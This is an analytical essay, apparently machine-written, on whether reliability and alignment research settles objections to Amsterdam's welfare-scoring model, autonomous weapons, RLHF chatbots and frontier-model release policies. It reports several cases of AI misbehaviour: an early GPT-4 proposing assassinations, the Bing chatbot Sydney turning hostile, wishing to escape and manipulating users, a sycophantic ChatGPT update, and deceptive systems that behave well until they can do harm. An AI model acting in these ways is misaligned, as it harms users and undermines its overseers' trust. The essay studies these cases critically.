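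But a live pilot is a small deployment, and the people in it had no choice about taking part. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The earlier test on old applications had been harmless, but its result for the reweighted model was wrong.

Cancelling the model did not end the bias in Amsterdam's welfare checks. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. This is a good objection to cancelling a model for bias alone, but it is weaker here. Smart Check was about as biased as the caseworkers, no better at finding errors and prone to starting more investigations, so there was little reason to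 use it.

De Zwart and the Participation Council had said the city should not score applicants, but the city spent two more years working out how to score them fairly. De Zwart said officials had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and had still continued with "fundamentally a bad idea". City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Council member Elisabeth IJmker said the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile people at all.

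The complaint is right that the tests could not settle the recipients' objection. If the model had passed its pilot, the city would probably have deployed it, and the objection would have been just as valid or invalid as before. The recipients got the outcome they wanted because the model failed, and with a higher threshold and a luckier sample it might have passed. Still, the council had feared discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that risk was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot, and that she had always thought the caseworkers discriminated too.

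More safeguards would probably not have persuaded the recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which mentions Smart Check, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

### What Amsterdam has done since

Asked in March 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said, "Niente, zero, nada. We're not going to do that anymore." The city has not given up on algorithms in general. Six weeks before the cancellation, the city executive called a ban undesirable and unnecessary in its reply to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The executive promised to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms and to discuss with the city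 council how far bias could be excluded.

The month after the cancellation, Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) called for a mandatory human rights test with binding results and a ban on using people's origin in risk profiles. Amsterdam had carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check but still went ahead with the pilot.

In Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), a city official says that the city's assessment of a digital project now always starts with the question "should we even want to do this?" The Participation Council raised the same question in 2022, but it also matters who gets to answer it.

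Amsterdam also planned to measure its caseworkers' bias properly. In a 2024 letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how common errors are among people nobody suspects, which past investigations can't show. They would have given Smart Check better training data, and they can show whether caseworkers are overlooking some groups and harassing others. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

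Some of the city's newer algorithms help people get money. Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes one, in use since July 2025, that identifies which low-income residents' requests for tax relief qualify. An employee makes the final decision. The city also automatically grants about 5% of applications for a benefit paid to entrepreneurs, by default trusting what the applicant has written, according to the Algorithm Register. A mistake by these tools is more likely to cost the city money or delay an applicant than to send an investigator to someone's home.

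De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The Algorithm Register now lists a roughly similar tool for low-income schemes. When the tool cannot determine whether someone qualifies, that person receives a letter inviting them to apply.

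## Autonomous weapons: reliability research and the case for a ban

Many opponents of autonomous weapons object to a machine choosing whom to kill, however well it chooses, much as Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed scoring welfare applicants even if the city did it fairly. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some have existed for decades, such as the guns on warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that steers itself into a tank its operator has picked out is only partly autonomous. The most controversial kind would search an area for people and attack those it classified as enemies.

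### Which objections research could remove

The laws of war require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, or fires on surrendering soldiers, will break these laws. Objections based on such errors concern the machine's performance, so better engineering could in principle remove them.

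Other objections would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing a person requires human judgment, which an army has no right to delegate to a machine. Autonomous weapons could also make wars easier to start, because a government that sends robots has to justify fewer soldiers' deaths to voters. Leaders of robotics companies warned, as Lawfare reports, that the weapons would allow wars larger than ever and faster than humans can comprehend. More reliable weapons could well make wars larger and more frequent, since generals will use a weapon more if they trust it.

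Accountability is harder to classify. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. A more predictable weapon would weaken this argument, because a commander who knows what the weapon will do can fairly be blamed for the result. But a reliable weapon's rare failures might be even harder to foresee.

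Asaro's objection also has critics, who argue that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either, and that a civilian might reasonably care more about surviving than about who or what makes the decision. Asaro's supporters can reply that a person decided to fire the shell. This is a moral disagreement, and no test of a weapon could settle it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, addressed the objection that robots would break the laws of war. The US Army funded the research, and his final report was titled *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009).

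Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan designed an "ethical governor", named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that carries it out, and can block the strike.

The governor turns information from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It checks these against a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and a list of obligations, which come from the orders alone. The governor allows a strike only if it would break no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The program runs only while a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

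If the strike is permitted, the governor estimates the damage from different weapons and release points to find the least harmful way to carry it out. The collateral damage it allows depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. It allows none at 1, low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The researchers described these limits as purely hypothetical.

Researchers built a prototype governor and tested it on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because its rules protected cemeteries as cultural sites. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

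These demonstrations showed that the program could apply rules to facts supplied by the simulation. A real drone would have to identify soldiers from imperfect images, and some fighters dress as civilians. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate target recognition was "a major assumption" of their research. The governor therefore did not address misidentification, which is probably the most serious practical objection.

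The governor also left the hardest legal judgment to people. Whether the harm to civilians is excessive depends on the attack's military value, which somebody has to enter as a number. If a commander rates every target 5, the governor will permit a high level of collateral damage every time.

### Better than soldiers

Arkin argued that robots, though imperfect, could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, which would save civilian lives. He relied partly on a US Army survey from Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians. A robot has no anger or wish for revenge, and it doesn't need to shoot first in self-defence because an army can accept losing it. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a later essay, calls some of Arkin's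 design dated but accepts his standard of comparing robots with the average soldier rather than with moral perfection.

This argument compares a robot with an unaided soldier, but an army could give the soldier better tools. Asaro wanted researchers to work on technology that improves human decisions, and Arkin welcomed such systems too. If the governor's warning about the cemetery appeared on a pilot's screen, the pilot could call off the strike and would still be responsible for the decision. A remote-controlled robot would also remove the need to shoot first, as long as the enemy could not jam its radio link. Much of the benefit Arkin hoped for may therefore not require autonomy.

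Arkin wanted a moratorium on deployment but not a ban (*Ron Arkin's 2013 argument for a moratorium on deployment*, 2014). In *Counterpoint*, he calls the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but he would use autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea.

A weapon can be reliable enough for one place and disastrous in another, which is a reason to limit where it may be used. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. In a town with 50 fighters and 10,000 civilians, it would mark about 48 fighters and 100 civilians for attack. In a closed border zone with 50 fighters and 10 civilians, it would probably mark no civilians.

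A moratorium addresses objections that research can resolve, because it keeps the weapons out of use until the evidence is good enough. People who share Asaro's objection think it only postpones the wrong. Arkin told fellow researchers that if their work had any value, someone would eventually use it in a military system.

### The campaign for a ban

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that robots could tell civilians from fighters or judge whether the harm from an attack was excessive. In 2012 he also criticised military researchers for calling machines "ethical" or "humane", which he thought made people overestimate what the machines could do.

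Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. It became part of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began campaigning publicly for a ban in 2013. By March 2018, 22 countries had endorsed its call for a ban, according to a briefing from Stop Killer Robots (2018).

The campaigners used both kinds of objection. The risk that a robot might mistake a child for a soldier was easy to explain, and in 2013 few engineers would have denied it. But this argument was bound to weaken as image recognition improved. The campaign has since put more emphasis on objections that don't depend on how well the machines work, such as the loss of human control and "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data.

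In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict. It also recommended restricting where, when and against which targets armies could use the rest. An arms company could avoid the ban on unpredictable weapons by making its weapons more predictable, but the ban on weapons that target people would still apply.

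### The Pentagon's directive and the American case at the UN

The Pentagon made reliability a condition of deployment in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that one purpose was to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the operators did not intend to hit. The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they need not approve each target.

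The original directive works more like drug licensing than the "quasi-moratorium" Arkin called it, because a weapon that passes review can be used. But unlike a drug company, the Pentagon judges its own evidence.

The United States presented its humanitarian argument in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons that April. It lists five ways the technology could protect civilians. Weapons could disarm themselves after use, and software could alert commanders to civilians nearby or predict the effects of a strike. Automated targeting could be more accurate, and robots could reduce the need for soldiers to return fire immediately. The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it.

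Most of the examples are weak evidence for full autonomy. The paper notes that American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, on hundreds of missions, before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This shows the value of accuracy, but people had chosen the target. Another example, software that finds objects in drone video, is not a weapon. Yet *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also includes, among the uses of autonomy, attacking targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The record of guided bombs provides little evidence of how safe such attacks would be.

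In another 2020 statement, *Agenda item 5(d)*, the United States suggested that the UN group start by cataloguing ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians. That would have moved the discussion from whether to allow autonomous weapons to how to use them well.

Arkin's ideas had reached the talks by then. He had debated Sharkey there in 2014, and the UN had published his *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017). But the 2018 working paper's footnotes cite manufacturers' product pages and military documents, not Arkin. The paper also openly describes precise weapons as militarily efficient as well as humane. Arkin's research probably made the humanitarian argument more respectable, but there is little reason to think the United States would have supported a ban without it.

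### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic used the reliability argument to refuse a military use of its language model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

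In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for refusing to support mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would hold even if the model never made a mistake. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the oversight and guardrails they would need did not yet exist. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

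If that research had succeeded, it would have removed Anthropic's main reason for refusing. This is not dishonest, because a company that thinks its country may need autonomous weapons should want them to work. But Anthropic is not an ally of people who want a permanent ban.

Anyone who objects to an autonomous weapon on grounds of reliability concedes that it would be acceptable if it worked well enough, and gives a lot of power to whoever decides what is enough. In his statement, Amodei does not specify an error rate, test or type of mission that would satisfy Anthropic. The Pentagon could one day run its own tests and announce that a model had passed, and the company would have to dispute the results or find another reason to refuse. If it then appealed to human dignity, its earlier argument would look like a pretext.

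The argument can still persuade officers who care little about a machine's moral standing but don't want a weapon that fires on their own troops. It can also delay deployment while governments write rules. Someone who objects on both grounds can use it safely by stating both from the start.

Anthropic's concerns did not persuade the Pentagon. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company that they were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave it three days to agree. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. Its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

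According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If that is true, Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented any deployment. The refusal also could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model.

Two courts ruled differently on the punishment. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns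 on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

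Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether anyone should build them. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at a hearing that AI's unpredictability helped justify the Pentagon's distrust. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If the ruling stands, other developers will have a strong financial reason not to set reliability conditions.

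### The Geneva decision

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An all-night session in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia objected, and the states settled for a much weaker plan to keep working on an instrument without saying what it would contain. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that more than 100 states had wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

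Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. States first proposed to "negotiate" a "protocol" but agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped during the last night. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, the talks will continue until 2028, and the states have not decided whether the result will be legally binding.

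Russia would have objected to the word "negotiate" even without research on ethical robots, since its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The governments that resist a ban mostly want these weapons or fear facing an enemy that has them. Reliability research has given some of them a better public argument, but it probably hasn't changed many votes.

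Reliability research could matter more in the next two years. One draft in Geneva would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" existing law, adding new rules only where necessary. The existing laws of war deal largely with objections that engineers can remove, such as a weapon's failure to distinguish civilians from fighters. If the new instrument only restates those laws, an army could lawfully use any autonomous weapon that performs well enough in tests. If it bans autonomous weapons that target people, as the Red Cross recommends, those weapons would be unlawful however well they performed.

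## Training on human feedback: did alignment research make chatbots releasable?

Companies could legally release chatbots in the early 2020s, but were held back mostly by fear of embarrassment. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. In November 2022 Meta put Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, on a public website. Meta took the site down after three days of complaints that the model produced plausible nonsense.

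Thirteen days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI had done much to develop this method. If RLHF is why ChatGPT stayed online when Tay and Galactica were withdrawn, those researchers helped start a commercial race that many of them feared.

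Meta and OpenAI also presented their models differently. Meta had advertised Galactica as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles, while OpenAI admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) quotes Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, as saying that Galactica made things up less than other models, but that "the gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big".

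The embarrassment over Galactica changed Meta's behaviour for a while. When Meta released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed this restriction on the reaction to Galactica. Five months later, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

### How the training works

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages list one question after another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

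First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs in which one answer is better than the other. The researchers used these pairs to train a separate "reward model", which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

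P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

Third, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. Nobody had to rate these answers, which is why the method is affordable. But the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, and too much training on its scores produces answers that score higher than the contractors would rate them. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model diverged from the version trained in the first step.

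### What InstructGPT could do

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was first given examples of how to follow instructions. The final training run used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, the company would get more for its money from alignment than from larger models.

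The safety gains were smaller. In tasks that called for using only the supplied text, the model made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as many without that instruction, and more when told to be toxic. It was no less biased. The contractors had put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and the model usually obeyed harmful instructions.

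InstructGPT would therefore not have prevented another Tay, because Tay's users were trying to get it to write offensive messages. OpenAI had to train later models to refuse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback only to be helpful. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version, and a further round of human feedback made the model more cautious. Human feedback can make a model more obedient or more cautious, depending on which answers the raters reward.

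Developers have since added other methods. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps the formula above but replaces an answer's score with a measure of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began. Another, KTO, needs only a rating of good or bad for each answer, not a comparison between answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a model, guided by written principles, to do much of the comparing. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check.

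Developers often combine these methods. In *Llama 4*, Lockwood quotes Meta as saying it trained that model with a little imitation, then reinforcement learning, then a little DPO.

### Nielsen's charge

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". If ChatGPT had behaved like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, he wrote, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages. He argued that better behaviour attracts customers and investors and reassures governments, so companies build more powerful systems sooner. He compared alignment methods to the controls that determine when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

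Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that faster progress is dangerous even if the systems stay under control. He expects very capable AI to help people discover weapons such as engineered viruses, and thinks one company's well-behaved model offers little protection when others can build or modify their own. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a freely available model could be retrained for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful in creating pandemic agents. Nielsen believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. Wei Dai has raised a more general version of this worry about visible progress.

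In 2023 he had been torn, because researchers learn most from working on real systems. He called this the "alignment dilemma": the work that might make AI safe may also bring dangerous AI closer.

The comparison with Tay overstates his case. Tay was a much weaker system, and it learned from whoever talked to it. Without RLHF, OpenAI could still have trained a chatbot to imitate good conversations, as it did in the first step of InstructGPT. That chatbot is the one to compare with ChatGPT when judging what RLHF contributed.

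### Days or weeks

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, answered the charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

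Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had probably caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the extra money 2% to 5% of the total. If progress were proportional to spending, the extra money would speed up AI progress by 1 to 2.5 weeks over a year.

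Christiano thought a single year's increase would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in all. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the new money would go directly to the most advanced systems and because Google and Microsoft were now racing. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks.

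The $10 billion now looks low. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, mainly to build data centres for AI. But the size of the boom doesn't show how much of it ChatGPT caused. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had only shown the public what language models could already do, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if it would have caused the same excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most 15 weeks.

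However, that limit applies to the launch of ChatGPT, not to RLHF. OpenAI had also used human feedback on GPT-4, so without RLHF, neither product might have existed in the form people liked.

### Whether it would have come anyway

Christiano also claimed that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits.

The evidence on imitation is mixed. In the InstructGPT study, the contractors preferred the fully trained model to the one trained only by imitation 73% of the time. But the imitation-only model was the least toxic of those tested, though its answers may have been too short or garbled to be offensive. Christiano pointed to a later pair of OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and judged the difference between them real but modest. Others in the discussion replied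 that models that are similar on average can still differ greatly in their worst answers, which are the ones companies fear.

RLHF was not enough by itself to make a model famous. A few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, also trained with RLHF, to software developers, and the public hardly noticed. ChatGPT was free, needed no technical knowledge and held a conversation. Willison's *ChatGPT launch* quotes a report that some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

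Habryka doubted that other companies would soon have adopted RLHF. He could think of only one other company, Anthropic, that had built the infrastructure for it in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. Google's DeepMind had also used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on that project, had previously led the RLHF team at OpenAI. However, researchers elsewhere had used human feedback as a reward in dialogue and translation by 2019, so the basic idea was not limited to people from OpenAI.

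After ChatGPT, other companies quickly took up the method, and researchers at Stanford published DPO within six months. This supports Christiano's view that somebody would have done the work once it was obviously valuable. It is weaker evidence about when they would have done it, because these people could build on published research and had just seen a product succeed. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, years earlier, in 2018 or 2019. If so, the date depended heavily on who happened to try.

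### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that he was not happily married.

Microsoft had some warning. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of Sydney in India since late 2020. In November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and told him nobody would listen if he reported it. Fortune could not confirm that the messages were genuine, but they resemble what Roose and others saw.

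OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to move more slowly and train the model further, because Sydney might give inaccurate or unhinged answers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had delayed the launch to build a "safety harness", and that some problems only appear when the public uses a system.

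Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, but it kept Sydney running. It limited the length of conversations and had the chatbot decline to discuss its feelings. MobileSyrup reports that Microsoft later relaxed the limits as updates reduced the strange answers.

This is strong evidence that bad behaviour no longer kept a chatbot out of use. It also supports one of Christiano's less noticed arguments, that companies without RLHF would have found cruder fixes for obvious problems, because a cap on conversation length is a very crude fix.

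Habryka drew the opposite lesson. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation and not with RLHF. If that was right, Sydney showed what a chatbot would be like without RLHF, and Habryka thought such a chatbot would be commercially unviable. Another participant answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since older models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* quotes figures showing that by the middle of 2023 ChatGPT had about 200 million monthly users and, on computers, nearly twice as many daily sessions as Bing search. But Bing had been far behind Google for years, so its chatbot's behavior can explain only part of the gap.

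Fear of embarrassment may have deterred companies from releasing chatbots until ChatGPT succeeded, and much less afterwards. Meta withdrew Galactica before ChatGPT, when a company lost little by retreating. Microsoft launched Sydney afterwards, when it had a chance to take users from Google. Google had kept its own chatbot technology, LaMDA, from the general public, but released a product based on it within four months of ChatGPT. If so, any effect RLHF had in making chatbots releasable was concentrated in ChatGPT's launch, and competition was the main reason for the releases that followed.

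Nobody can directly test whether RLHF made ChatGPT releasable. That would have required offering the public two free chatbots in November 2022, built on the same model, one trained by imitation alone and the other with RLHF. The closest comparisons differ in too many other ways. Text-davinci-003 lacked the chat page, Sydney had a different underlying model and an uncertain training history, and Galactica had a different purpose. These cases show that good behaviour was not sufficient for success and, by February 2023, was not necessary for release, but they don't show whether a ruder ChatGPT would have stayed online through its first week.

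### A step towards harder problems

Christiano expected RLHF to fail eventually, and he developed it mainly so that he could study remedies. People cannot reliably judge answers they don't understand, and a deceptive system could behave well until it had an opportunity to do harm. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Such remedies also train a model on expensive human judgments, so researchers first had to show that this kind of training worked at all.

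This has partly proved true. Constitutional AI applies the idea that models can help evaluate models. Researchers have also used models trained with RLHF to study faults that the training itself encourages, such as flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised users for almost anything, and the company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The update is a realistic example of a model learning to please its judges instead of serving them, a problem that would have been hard to study without RLHF. But debate is still mainly a research project, while commercial use of RLHF spread through the industry in about a year.

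One critic told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no benefit to offset its harm. He replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. The reply is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. The sooner RLHF arrived because of his work, the more it hastened dangerous AI and the more extra time it gave safety researchers.

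The objection Christiano found most compelling was about that extra time. Most of the follow-up research worked poorly on GPT-3 and began to work well only on stronger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something else. He still thought the work had been worthwhile, but he did not think improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment research. He wrote that each new project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

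## Frontier models: tests and safeguards as conditions of release

Sydney's behavior at worst embarrassed Microsoft, but as language models improved, companies building the most capable ones, called frontier models, began to worry that customers might use them to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. Since 2023 these companies have published rules for when they will withhold a model and what they must do before releasing it.

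### If-then rules

Under most of these rules, if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the company may release it only with specified safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It required Level 3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

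To apply such a rule, the company tests what the model can do, often using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. If the results are below the threshold, the company can release the model with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise, it must either add the stricter safeguards and satisfy itself that they work, or withhold the model.

Under the rule, the company names in advance a kind of model it will not release without a certain test result or safeguard. Engineers then know which result they need or what they have to build, and once they have it, the company's stated reason for waiting is gone. The rule does not address the objection that nobody should release such a model on any terms.

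An AI company that sets its release threshold before training a model is not yet under pressure to earn money from a finished product, and it will find a bad result harder to explain away later. Amsterdam never said how much bias it would accept in its welfare model, so the decision came down to one politician's judgment. But an AI company that sets its threshold early still judges its own evidence, as the Pentagon does when it reviews its own weapons.

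OpenAI and Anthropic met their own conditions for release in different ways in 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the model was below the company's capability threshold. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had reached its own capability threshold, so it added the safeguards required at that threshold.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), attackers could retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company would then have no way to add safeguards or take the model back.

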